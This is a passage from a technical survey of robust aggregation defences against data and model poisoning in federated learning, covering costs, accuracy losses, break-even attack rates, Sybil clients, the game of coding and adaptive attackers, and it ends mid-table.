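| Plain average | 1.2 | −0.94 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Norm bounding | 1.16 | 0.62 |

Norm bounding does the least harm when nobody attacks and gives the weakest protection here. A tighter limit on update size would protect better but also shrink more of the honest clients' updates.

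Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers. The median and the trimmed mean treat each number separately, so their result can combine values from many clients. Krum and norm bounding treat each update as a whole. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum.

### Computation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences and listed how their computation grows with the number of clients, n, and the number of parameters, d:

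| Rule | Computation grows with | Increase from 100 to 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | d × n | 10 times |
| Median | d × n | 10 times |
| Trimmed mean | d × n × log n | 15 times |
| Krum | d × n² | 100 times |

Krum's computation grows fastest with the number of clients because it compares every pair of them. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 clients and 499,500 among 1,000. But for the radio classifier, which has 14,626 parameters, 1,000 clients would require only about 7 billion subtractions per round, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

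Zhang and colleagues also measured running times while training a small model on handwritten digits. The median, Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC, which finds the direction in which updates differ most, took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which examines each client's model in detail, took 1.71 million times as long.

Most of these multiples amount to little extra time, because averaging is so fast. If averaging takes a millisecond, Krum and the median take at most about 0.05 seconds per round and DnC takes 0.7 seconds. But DeepSight would take 28 minutes per round, or about six days over 300 rounds.

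More computation can give a stronger guarantee. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues explain in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) that when the defender uses the median or trimmed mean, the error an attacker can cause may grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 262,144 parameters, that is a factor of 512. Stronger filters avoid this growth, but older versions were too slow for large models.

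In its developers' tests with 100 clients, the RandEigen filter took about 2.5 seconds per round, while two older strong filters took about 37. Over 100 rounds, that is about four minutes instead of an hour. At a hypothetical server price of $3 an hour, RandEigen would add about $0.20 to a training run and the older filters about $3. At these prices, the cost of computation would rarely determine whether a small federation should filter.

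### Communication and trusted data

A server that can read every update needs no extra messages to filter them. If encryption hides the updates from the server, comparing them can require a lot of traffic. *PRoVeFL* (2026) measured this traffic using two servers and a model with 100,000 parameters. Checking the size of updates took 0.005 GB regardless of the number of clients, while Krum took over 26 GB with 200 clients.

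*Cost-TrustFL* (Yang, Xu et al., 2025) reports that Amazon's cloud service charges $0.09 per GB for data sent to other clouds. At that price, 100 rounds would cost $234 with Krum and about five cents with the size check if all of this traffic crossed between clouds.

Some filters also need trusted data. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as the one the server computes from its trusted dataset. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it was the best defence against model poisoning. Its average accuracy on handwritten digits was 92.0%, compared with 62.4% for plain averaging.

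The dataset can be small. Cost-TrustFL, which extends this approach, uses 100 examples for each cloud. A hundred labelled photos of everyday objects cost very little, but medical scans may need a specialist to label them. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that trusted data are also often impractical because the server can't easily find out what the clients' data look like, and collecting similar data may defeat the federation's purpose of protecting privacy.

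### Why no filter is free in the worst case

In the five-client example, the filters' results differed from the correct average mainly because the client that sent 2.2 looked like an attacker. Every rule that guards against a given number of attackers has this problem to some extent.

Let f be the number of attackers present and f̂ the number the server guards against. Suppose there are no attackers (f = 0), and f̂ of the n clients propose 1 while the rest propose 0. The correct average is f̂/n. But the server would receive the same proposals if everyone who proposed 1 were malicious. In that case all the honest clients would have proposed 0, and a robust rule would have to return 0. It therefore returns 0 here too, an error of f̂/n.

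Theorists compare this error with how much the honest updates differ from each other. They divide the squared error by the variance of the honest updates, meaning their average squared distance from their own average. Here the variance is (f̂/n) × (1 − f̂/n), so the ratio is

(f̂/n)² / [(f̂/n) × (1 − f̂/n)] = f̂/(n − f̂).

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that the worst-case error without attackers rises with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. ("Byzantine" is the field's term for clients that may send anything at all.) Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to cases where attackers are present. If f̂ is at least f, the worst-case ratio for any robust rule is at least

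f̂/(n − f − f̂).

They also constructed a rule whose ratio is at most 84 times this bound. The bound is therefore "order-optimal", meaning no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

With no attackers, the factor is:

| Clients (n) | Attackers guarded against (f̂) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

These factors measure error in the combined update, not points of model accuracy. A factor of 0.11 means that, in the worst case, the squared error is at least 11% of the variance among honest updates. If all honest clients sent the same update, the variance would be zero and a robust rule would make no error. The error on ordinary data can also be smaller than in the worst case. In the five-client example, the bound is 25% of the variance, but the trimmed mean's squared error was only about 10%.

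Chen and colleagues proved that on some problems a robust rule never reaches the best model, however long training lasts. The remaining error is proportional to the same factor and to how much the clients' data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which analysed the median and the trimmed mean, had already described an unavoidable error from robustness. But it assumed that all the machines drew their data from the same distribution, so it left out the extra error from uneven data.

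Guarding against too few attackers is much more dangerous. Suppose two of the five clients send −10, and the other three send 1.0, 1.3 and 2.2. A trimmed mean that guards against one attacker drops one −10 and the 2.2, and returns (−10 + 1.0 + 1.3) / 3 ≈ −2.57. The attackers can make the result as bad as they like by sending more extreme numbers. Chen and colleagues proved that this can also make a whole training run move ever further from a good model.

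### Which clients bear the loss

Most of the harm from a filter can fall on a few clients. If a hospital treats patients with a rare condition, its updates may look unusual in every round. A filter that keeps excluding them produces a model that works worse for those patients, even if average accuracy barely changes. The hospital may then leave, and the federation loses the hospital's data altogether.

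*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) studies this problem using the natural division of patients between hospitals. It notes that standard evaluations instead split benchmark datasets among 20 to 100 artificial clients. Those splits can't show which real institutions a filter would harm.

Some robust rules give more weight to hospitals with more data to preserve accuracy. An attacker's influence then depends on its share of the data rather than its share of the hospitals. A single hospital with more than half the data could control the result even if every other hospital were honest.

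The paper also separates the damage an attacker does from the loss of the compromised hospital's honest update. In the five-client example, even a perfect filter would return 1.325 under attack instead of 1.2, because the attacker replaced the honest update of 0.7. Counting this difference as preventable damage overstates the benefit of defence.

### Measured losses

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules with no attackers present. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten categories, and divided the photos unevenly among 1,000 clients.

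| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by trimming) | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum did so badly because it uses only one client's update in each round. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photos, or about 50 per client, so that update reflects very little data. Multi-Krum averages several updates and avoided nearly all of this loss.

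The trimmed mean lost no accuracy, but its effect on accuracy depends on how many values it drops. Chen and colleagues measured this with 16 clients and the same photos. They varied both f̂, from 0 (plain averaging) to 7, and how evenly the ten categories were spread over the clients. The table shows accuracy without an attack.

| f̂ | Worst-case factor | Nearly even data | Moderately uneven | Very uneven |
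|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.2% | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 79.5% | 77.3% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 77.1% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 77.9% | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 77.9% | 75.0% | 43.4% |

Stronger protection reduces accuracy more when clients' data differ more, as the theory suggests. Guarding against seven attackers lowered accuracy by 2.4 points when the data were nearly even across clients and by 22.2 points when they were very uneven. But the theoretical factor doesn't predict the size of the loss. The factor more than doubled between f̂ = 4 and f̂ = 7, while accuracy on the nearly even data hardly changed.

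Fang and colleagues found that filtering raised error rates on other tasks too. On shopping records from 40 clients, the error rate without an attack was 17% with plain averaging, 21% with the trimmed mean and 23% with the median. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 18%, 21% and 23%. On handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, the median and the trimmed mean raised the error rate by at most about one percentage point, while Krum doubled it from 5% to 10%.

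With nobody attacking, Yang, Xu and colleagues measured 89.1% accuracy for plain averaging, 88.5% for Krum and 89.8% for the trimmed mean, also on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean's small lead may be chance, since discarding honest updates shouldn't normally improve a model. Krum lost 0.6 points, compared with 39.7 in the 2021 comparison. The later experiment had 90 clients instead of 1,000, so each client had about 11 times as much data, which probably explains part of the difference. A defender therefore can't tell from a published table how much accuracy Krum will lose unless their own federation is similar to the one tested.

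### New rules that report almost no loss

Several recent filters aim to protect the model without reducing its accuracy when nobody attacks. RandEigen, by Lee and colleagues, matched the accuracy of plain averaging on images of handwritten digits (94.5%) and clothing (81.1%). But when the task was judging whether film reviews were positive, accuracy fell from 94.45% to 92.47%. Lee and colleagues say the filter removes some honest updates because they are outliers. Their theoretical guarantee covers attackers who control less than a twelfth of the clients, although the filter also worked in experiments where attackers controlled 20%.

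In Fang and colleagues' FoundationFL, the server instead picks the client update furthest from the extremes in each round, adds copies of it to the pool, and then applies the median or trimmed mean. In the five-client example, the server would pick 1.3. Adding two copies would raise the trimmed mean from 1.03 to 1.14, closer to the correct 1.2.

Without an attack, FoundationFL with the trimmed mean had the same error rate as plain averaging on digits, clothing, shopping records and motion-sensor data. But Fang and colleagues rounded error rates to whole percentage points, so the filter could have raised the error rate by nearly one point without it showing in their results. An increase that small matters when attacks are rare. If an attack would raise the error rate by 50 points without the filter and not at all with it, a 0.9-point increase from filtering would be worth accepting only if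 more than 1.8% of training runs were attacked.

In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) proposes a filter that measures how far each update is from the median and reduces the weight of clear outliers only. In a round with no clear outliers, the result is exactly the plain average, so the filter doesn't reduce accuracy.

Honest clients can still be clear outliers. With FedTether's published settings, the client that sent 2.2 in the five-client example would get a score of about 18, far above the limit of 3, and its weight would drop to almost zero. The result would be 0.95, further from the correct 1.2 than the median is. An example with a single parameter probably exaggerates the problem, but it shows that the absence of attackers doesn't guarantee the absence of outliers.

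Al-Masri's experiments are encouraging. When three of ten clients mounted a subtle attack on the photo task, FedTether reached 68.5% accuracy, plain averaging 68.1% and the median 49.2%. But results varied by about five points between repeated runs, so five runs per method are too few to rule out a loss of two or three points. In a larger test with 50 clients, FedTether scored 60.1% and plain averaging 61.2%. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the filter.

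### How often attacks must come for a filter to pay

The experiment by Chen and colleagues includes everything needed to calculate a break-even point, because they also ran it with four attackers among the 16 clients. The attackers sent large random numbers. With nearly even data, the accuracies were:

| | Nobody attacks | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80.24% | 10.01% |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = 4 | 77.93% | 75.80% |

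With ten categories, 10% is no better than guessing. The filter saved the model, but it also cost accuracy in runs without an attack.

1. Without an attack, the filter lowers accuracy by 80.24 − 77.93 = 2.31 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, C_D is therefore 0.0231, ignoring computation and other expenses.
2. An attack lowers accuracy by 80.24 − 10.01 = 70.23 points without the filter and by 77.93 − 75.80 = 2.13 points with it. The benefit of defence, Δ, is 70.23 − 2.13 = 68.10 points, or 0.681.
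3. The break-even attack frequency is C_D/Δ = 0.0231/0.681 ≈ 3.4%.

The filter pays for itself if attackers target more than about one training run in 30. Other expenses would raise this break-even frequency only slightly. For example, if each point of accuracy is worth $1,000 and the filter also costs $200 per run in computation, the cost of defending, C_D, becomes $2,510 and the break-even frequency rises to 3.7%.

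The result depends much more on whether the server guards against enough attackers:

| Attackers guarded against | Accuracy, nobody attacks | Accuracy, four attackers | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.63% | 9.85% | never pays |
| 3 | 78.28% | 25.70% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 77.93% | 75.80% | 3.4% |
| 7 | 77.87% | 74.02% | 3.6% |

The break-even frequency more than triples if the server guards against one attacker too few, but barely changes if it guards against three too many. When the number of attackers is uncertain, a server with similar clients should therefore guard against more rather than fewer.

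When nobody attacks, filtering lowers accuracy more if the data are uneven. With very uneven data and f̂ = 4, the filter lowers accuracy from 65.61% to 48.47% without an attack and raises it from 10.01% to 54.58% under attack. The break-even attack frequency is therefore about 28%.

The filtered model did better under attack than without one, probably because the filter kept a larger share of the honest values. The trimmed mean always drops eight of the 16 values for each parameter. Without an attack, all eight are honest, but when four attackers send extreme numbers, about half of the dropped values are malicious.

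All these break-even figures assume an attack that destroys an undefended model. Against a weak attack, the same filter may never be worth using. In the 2021 experiments, data poisoning by a realistic share of clients lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. Using the median lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with nobody attacking, so a defender expecting that attack would do better to accept the damage, even if the attack were certain. Norm bounding did not measurably lower accuracy in the same comparison, so it would be worth using if it prevented even a small part of the damage.

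## How the number of clients shifts the balance

Each break-even attack frequency above applies to a federation of one size. When more honest clients join, each poisoned client has less influence on the shared model. But the server also incurs c_D for more clients, and a model with more users may be more worth attacking.

If the attacker's reward stays the same, adding clients can eventually make a federation not worth attacking, though it can also make it not worth running. If the reward grows in proportion to the number of clients, size alone does not deter attackers. Size also gives little protection when the attacker can easily add clients, unless the server combines clients' reports in a way that makes extra identities useless.

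### How much dilution helps

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution in a very small federation. The clients were simulated airline operators that trained a shared model on engine sensor data, partly to recognise engines close to failure. One malicious operator set a temperature reading far below normal in 30% of its training data and labelled those engines healthy. The attack counted as successful when that reading caused the shared model to judge a failing engine healthy.

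| How the server combined updates | Attack success, four clients | Attack success, six clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.9% ± 7.9 | 45.8% ± 25.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 49.8% ± 22.1 | 18.2% ± 6.9 |
| Median | 49.8% ± 22.1 | 11.6% ± 3.4 |
| Krum | 6.4% ± 10.0 | 3.4% ± 2.1 |

With plain averaging, success fell by about half, although the attacker's share of the clients fell by only a third, from 25% to 17%.

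These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations. For six clients, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 14% to 78%, so the fall is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The choice of model to test may also have affected the results. Mitra and colleagues tested the version from the best training round. In a related experiment with four clients, success ranged from 14% to 100% between runs, and they attributed much of this variation to which round was best. They advise anyone with ten or more clients to repeat the tests at that size.

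Dilution also makes a filter less valuable. Krum lowered attack success by 88.5 points with four clients but by only 42.4 points with six. If running Krum lowers the defender's payoff by 0.05 in the filter game, the break-even attack frequency rises from 5.6% to 11.8%.

Dilution offers only limited protection against cruder attacks. The next table gives the model's error under plain averaging when it predicts how many flights an engine has left.

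| Attack | Four clients | Six clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| One client trains on flipped labels | 28.7 | 18.6 |
| One client reverses its update and doubles it | 73.6 | 36.4 |
| One client reverses its update and multiplies it by ten | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Two clients do the same | 84.0 | 84.0 |

Adding two clients removed most of the damage from flipped labels but none from the largest updates. More clients dilute each client's update, but with plain averaging an attacker can compensate by sending a larger one. Dilution therefore protects a federation only if the server also limits the size of updates, for example by norm bounding.

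### Large enough to deter, small enough to afford

The following rule is a simple derivation, not a published result. Suppose an attacker needs to control a share α of the n clients to win a prize worth G. The attack costs α × n × c_A, so it doesn't pay when

n ≥ G / (α × c_A).

Suppose also that the model is worth a fixed sum V to the server, however many clients train it. This is a fair approximation once accuracy has levelled off. The server pays n × c_D, so the federation is worth running while

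n ≤ V / c_D.

If the attacker's prize is $50,000, the attack requires poisoning 1% of clients, and each poisoned client costs the attacker $25, the attack stops being profitable at 50,000 / (0.01 × 25) = 200,000 clients, 2,000 of which would have to be poisoned. If the model is worth $100,000 and each client costs the server $0.10, the federation covers its costs up to 100,000 / 0.10 = 1,000,000 clients. Between 200,000 and 1,000,000 clients, the federation both deters the attacker and covers its costs.

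The server does best at the bottom of this range, with 200,000 clients, where it pays $20,000 and keeps $80,000. Each additional client adds cost without adding value.

The defender could also keep the system small and accept the attacks. If 10,000 clients are enough to train the model, they cost $1,000, and growing to 200,000 clients as a defence costs another $19,000. That is worth paying if an attack is certain and would do more than $19,000 of damage. A filter that prevented the same damage for less would be the better choice.

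The range vanishes when G/V is greater than α × c_A / c_D. In the example, G/V is 0.5 and the limit is 2.5, so the range would survive until the prize reached $250,000. It is more sensitive to some of the other values:

| Change to the example | Smallest size that deters | Largest size that pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacker needs 10% of clients | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacker needs 0.01% of clients | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
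| Poisoned client costs $5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Poisoned client costs $0.26 | 19,200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Each client costs the server $1 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

A robust aggregation rule helps by raising α, the fraction of clients the attacker needs. If the attacker needs 10% of clients instead of 1%, a federation a tenth of the size is enough to deter them. With plain averaging and no limit on update size, α can be so small that no affordable federation is large enough to deter an attack.

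Real attacks rarely have a sharp threshold. If success rises gradually with the attacker's share of clients, the attacker looks for the share that gives the most success per client, and α should be that share divided by its success rate. In the backdoor attack by Demir and colleagues, compromising ten of about 100 vehicles gave 20% success, which was more per vehicle than compromising 70 gave, so α should be 0.10 / 0.20 = 50%.

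An attacker's fixed costs reduce the number of clients needed to deter an attack. If the attack also costs $30,000 in engineering, the prize net of that cost is $20,000, and 80,000 clients are enough. But if one software flaw gives access to every device, c_A is close to zero and adding clients does not deter attackers.

### When the prize grows with the federation

A fixed prize is realistic for an attacker with one target, such as a single fraudulent payment that the model has to approve. An attacker who wants to defraud the model's users, or to damage a rival's product, gains more when there are more users.

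Suppose the prize is g dollars per client, so that G = g × n. The attack pays when g × n > α × n × c_A, which simplifies to g > α × c_A. With the values above, an attack is profitable exactly when the attacker gains more than $0.25 per client, regardless of the federation's size. The server can then deter the attacker only by raising α or c_A, or by lowering g.

In an intermediate case, the prize grows with the square root of the number of clients. If it is $50,000 at 10,000 clients, it is $500,000 at a million, where the attack costs $250,000. The attack remains profitable until there are four million clients, well beyond the number the server can afford.

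The model's value may also grow with the number of clients, particularly if the clients use the model. If each client adds more than c_D to that value, there is no size beyond which the federation stops being worth running.

### Lower payoffs per client, but fewer attacks

The rule helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Sagduyu and colleagues reported that the server's payoff per client falls as a federation grows, while Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that large deployments are hard to poison. The table uses the original example and assumes an attack would do $60,000 of damage.

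| Clients | Cost of an attack | Does the attacker attack? | Server's payoff | Payoff per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $12,500 | yes | $35,000 | $0.70 |
| 100,000 | $25,000 | yes | $30,000 | $0.30 |
| 200,000 | $50,000 | no | $80,000 | $0.40 |
| 500,000 | $125,000 | no | $50,000 | $0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | $250,000 | no | $0 | $0 |

The payoff per client falls from $0.70 to zero, except for a jump at the federation size where attacks stop. So a low payoff per client doesn't indicate that a federation is easy to attack.

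In Sagduyu and colleagues' admission game, a large enough pool of clients makes attacks unprofitable, although they also reported that the attacker's payoff rises with the number of clients. For example, suppose admitting a client costs the server c_D = 0.05 and poisoning one costs the attacker c_A = 0.1. Guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5, so admitting clients can add at most 0.5, and the server never admits more than ten. If there are n clients to choose from, each poisoned client has at most a 10/n chance of admission, so it lowers accuracy by at most 10/n on average. When n is above 100, this is less than the cost of poisoning the client, so the attacker doesn't attack.

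### When the attacker adds the clients

If anyone can register, the attacker can create fake clients, called Sybils, instead of taking over existing ones as assumed so far. To make up a share α of a federation with h honest clients, the attacker needs α × h / (1 − α) Sybils. For 1% of a federation with 200,000 honest clients, that is about 2,020. At $0.26 each, the price of a verified US account, they cost about $525, so the attack is easily worth it for the $50,000 prize.

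The median makes this attack much more expensive, because the attacker needs to control more than half of all clients. It would have to add over 200,000 identities for about $52,000, slightly more than the prize. If the attacker went ahead anyway, communicating with the fake clients would also cost the server about $20,000.

Extra identities help the attacker in ordinary federated learning. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attack came closer to its aim as the number of Sybil identities per malicious client rose from five to nine. Raising the share of real malicious clients from 4% to 40% had a more immediate effect, because each additional client contributed more data for designing the attack.

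Sybil identities can also corrupt the standard a server uses to judge updates. Tertulino and colleagues tested a defence that depended on the median size of the updates. When 15 Sybil identities joined ten hospitals, the median update came from a Sybil identity, and the defence failed.

### The game of coding

A line of research called the game of coding avoids this problem in a related setting. A server that lacks the computing power to do a computation itself gives the same task to several workers and pays them if it accepts their reports. The main application is machine learning coordinated by a blockchain, where anyone can sign up as a worker and most workers may be malicious.

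*Game of Coding* (2024) introduced the idea with one honest and one malicious worker. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024), in *Game of Coding*, a follow-up with the same main title, extended it to any number of malicious workers. The game has four steps:

1. The server announces a threshold, η. It will accept the reports only if the highest and lowest differ by at most η times the largest error an honest worker can make.
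2. Honest workers report the true value with a small random error. The attacker knows the true value and the threshold, but not the honest workers' errors.
3. If the reports differ by more than the threshold, the server rejects them all. It gets no result and the workers get no payment.
4. Otherwise, the server takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest reports as its estimate.

The threshold is at least 2, because one honest worker's value may be too high by the maximum error and another's too low by the same amount.

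Suppose the true value is 0, the honest worker's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and η is 4. The attacker's choices then include:

| Attacker reports | Chance that the server accepts | Average error if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 4.5 | 25% | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0% | – |

An attacker that tells a larger lie does more damage but is more likely to lose its payment. Similarly, a strict threshold gives the server more accurate results but fewer of them.

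The tutorial *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) works through a case where the server cares a great deal about getting a result. At its best threshold, 6.75, the server accepts 80.7% of the time with a mean squared error of 10.07, so a typical error is about 3.2 times the largest honest one. At the strictest threshold, 2, it would accept only 37% of the time, but a typical error would be about 1.4 times the largest honest one. In this game, a server can therefore get usable results when most workers are malicious, but those results can be much less accurate than an honest worker's.

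### Why extra identities are useless in this game

Only the highest and lowest reports affect the outcome. Suppose the honest worker reports 0.2, the attacker's identities all report 4, and the server accepts. The table compares the midpoint with two other ways of combining the reports.

| Attacker's identities | Midpoint | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.73 | 4 |
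| 9 | 2.1 | 3.62 | 4 |
| 99 | 2.1 | 3.96 | 4 |

The attacker could also use its extra identities to supply the lowest report. If one of them reported 0, the midpoint would fall to 2.0, closer to the true value. When the attacker supplies both extremes, the honest report lies between them, which limits how far the midpoint can be from the true value.

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues proved that with one honest worker, the server's best threshold and both sides' equilibrium payoffs are the same for any number of malicious workers. They showed that the attacker never does worse by replacing all its reports with copies of the most extreme one, and a single copy then has the same effect as many.

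The result depends on several assumptions:

- At least one worker is honest.
- Honest errors have a known limit and are equally likely to be too high or too low.
- The attacker can't see the honest errors before it reports.
- The attacker gains from larger errors and from acceptance.

This result depends on the attacker wanting the server to accept. In another of the tutorial's examples, the attacker still gains from large errors even when the server hardly ever accepts, so in equilibrium the server accepts nothing.

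The attacker's payoff also leaves out how many payments the attacker receives. If the server pays every worker separately, an attacker with 99 identities collects 99 payments and may lie less to protect this income. The proof shows only that extra identities don't increase the error, and the server's bill still grows with the number of identities.

More honest workers don't always help either. In the example with η = 4, an attacker who reports 4 has a 50% chance of acceptance against one honest worker but about 0.1% against ten, because all ten honest reports must be close enough to the attacker's. An attacker who values payment will move closer to the truth, while one who values it less may cause more rejections. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report one case where more honest workers raised the server's payoff and another where they lowered it.

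### Attackers whose aims the server doesn't know

To choose the best threshold in advance, the server has to know how the attacker weighs payment against damage. Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary*, showed that a server without this knowledge can learn a good threshold from experience. The server can't measure its error directly because it doesn't know the true value, but for each threshold it can infer the error from a self-interested attacker's acceptance rate. In the example with η = 4, an acceptance rate of 50% implies a mean squared error of about 5.1. The server can try many thresholds, record how often it accepts at each one, and calculate which serves it best.

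Proving that the chosen threshold is good can take many rounds. Suppose the server considers thresholds from 2 to 3, and its payoff changes by at most one unit when the threshold or the acceptance rate changes by one. The formula then requires about 119,000 rounds to get within 0.1 of the best payoff with 95% confidence. A faster version drops poor thresholds early. *Learning from Acceptance* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) also counts the losses from bad thresholds during learning, and gives a method whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

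Both methods assume the attacker considers only the current round. An attacker who planned ahead could behave well under lenient thresholds until the server settled on one, and then exploit it. The tutorial lists this as an open problem.

The framework now covers an attacker that adapts its false reports to the true value. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) proved in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* that adapting gives the attacker no advantage as long as it can't see the errors in the honest reports.

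### From one number to a whole model

*Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) solved the game for lists of numbers, such as model updates, with one honest and one malicious worker. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) then applied it to training. In every round, all workers compute the same update, and the server leaves the model unchanged if any two reports differ by too much.

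In one test, a threshold of 60 gave fast early progress then stalled at a high error, while a threshold of 10 started slowly and ended with a lower error. The method therefore begins with a loose threshold and tightens it as the updates get smaller. With this method, training provably improves at the same rate as ordinary training eventually, even if most workers are malicious.

Federated learning is still vulnerable to Sybil identities because most federations average their updates, and each extra identity pulls the average closer to the attacker's report, as the table above shows. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues point out that with averaging, an agreement threshold limits the error, but the error still grows with the number of malicious workers.

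Replacing the average with the midpoint wouldn't solve the problem, because federated clients train on different data and their honest updates can differ widely. The server usually doesn't know by how much. A threshold loose enough to accept updates from a hospital with unusual patients would also let an attacker distort the result considerably, while under a strict threshold that hospital's honest updates would block every round. The midpoint also ignores every update between the two extremes, so with thousands of clients it would waste nearly all of their data.

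An attacker in a federation may also have no interest in getting a round accepted. A rival who wants the project to fail gains from every rejected round, and under the agreement rule a single client can cause a rejection.

Backdoors are a further difficulty because the game measures damage by squared error, which is the same whether an attacker always pushes the estimate upwards or chooses up or down at random. Over many rounds of training, random pushes tend to cancel out, while pushes in one direction add up. VISTA's guarantee assumes that accepted updates are correct on average, which rules out the steady push a backdoor attacker would use.

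The game of coding therefore suits a server that can give several workers the same data and calculation. Those workers would all have to do the calculation, and repeat it whenever the server rejected their reports. At the 37% acceptance rate in the tutorial's strict example, the server would need an average of 2.7 attempts for each result.

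## Attackers who adjust to the filter

In the game of coding, a strict threshold makes the attacker submit a false report that is closer to the truth. An attacker in federated learning can similarly poison less strongly so that more of the harm gets past the filter.

A filter therefore tends to look better when tested against a fixed attack than against an attacker who adjusts to it. In one experiment below, the benefit of defence, Δ, falls from about 0.57 to 0.10 when the attacker adjusts.

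The server can respond with a stronger filter. How much stronger it should be depends on the cost of the extra strength, which the published games mostly leave out. In a simple extension that includes this cost, the server should make the filter half as strong if filtering costs four times as much, and should not filter at all above a certain cost.

### How adaptation shrinks the benefit of defence

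*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against two attackers, using images of handwritten digits. One attacker used a fixed backdoor attack. The other had practised against a simulation of the server's defence and adjusted its updates as training went on. The last two columns assume that both attacks would always succeed against plain averaging, as the fixed attack did in a related test on photos.

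| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Δ, fixed | Δ, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 83% | 99% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| CRFL (limits update size and adds noise) | 43% | 90% | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Meta-Stackelberg (described below) | 1% | 21% | 0.99 | 0.79 |

If running CRFL lowers the server's payoff by 0.05, results against the fixed attack suggest that CRFL is worth running once 9% of training runs come under attack. Against the adaptive attacker, the threshold is 50%.

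The reason is simple. An attacker who knows the filter picks whatever strength works best against it, so it does at least as well as any fixed attack that it could have used. The success rate with the filter, r_D, can only rise. If the fixed attack was also the best one against an undefended server, r_A stays the same and Δ can only fall. (A test with a weak fixed attack understates r_A as well, so its error could go either way.)

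An attacker who adapts to the filter can also stop being deterred by it. In the filter game's main example, r_A was 0.6, r_D was 0.1, the attack cost 0.3 and the filter cost 0.1. If the attacker finds a way to succeed 40% of the time against the filter, the attacker gains by attacking even when the filter is always on. The server's payoff then falls from −0.12 to −0.5, though the filter is still worth running.

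Testing several fixed attacks reduces the error. A second fixed attack, which used four times as many malicious clients, succeeded 23% of the time against the meta-Stackelberg defence, slightly more often than the adaptive attack. But against Krum and CRFL, it succeeded much less often than the adaptive attack.

### A game about the strength of poisoning

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, model this choice directly. Their game is zero-sum, and the server tries to minimise the most that the attacker can achieve. The game has four main quantities:

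- ρ, the poisoning strength, is the share of a malicious client's training samples that carry the backdoor trigger. It lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the strength of the filter, meaning how sharply the server cuts a client's weight as ρ rises.
- R is the client's reputation, which combines its past behaviour with the stability of its updates.
- θ is the score that the filter gives a completely clean update.

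A poisoned update scores θ − λρ. The client's weight in the shared model is R + θ − λρ, divided by the total for all clients. The attacker's payoff is this weight times ρ, added up over its clients. To keep the mathematics simple, Wehbi and colleagues treat the total as a constant, C. The attacker's payoff from one client is then

[(R + θ)ρ − λρ²] / C.

The first term grows with the amount of poison, and the second is the weight that the client loses by looking suspicious. The best response follows in three steps:

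1. The slope of the payoff is proportional to R + θ − 2λρ.
2. It is zero at ρ* = (R + θ)/(2λ), which is the best strength for the attacker.
3. ρ cannot exceed 1, so if λ is below (R + θ)/2, the attacker poisons every sample.

Take R + θ = 1 and λ = 1, and leave out the constant C.

| Share of samples poisoned (ρ) | Client's weight | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
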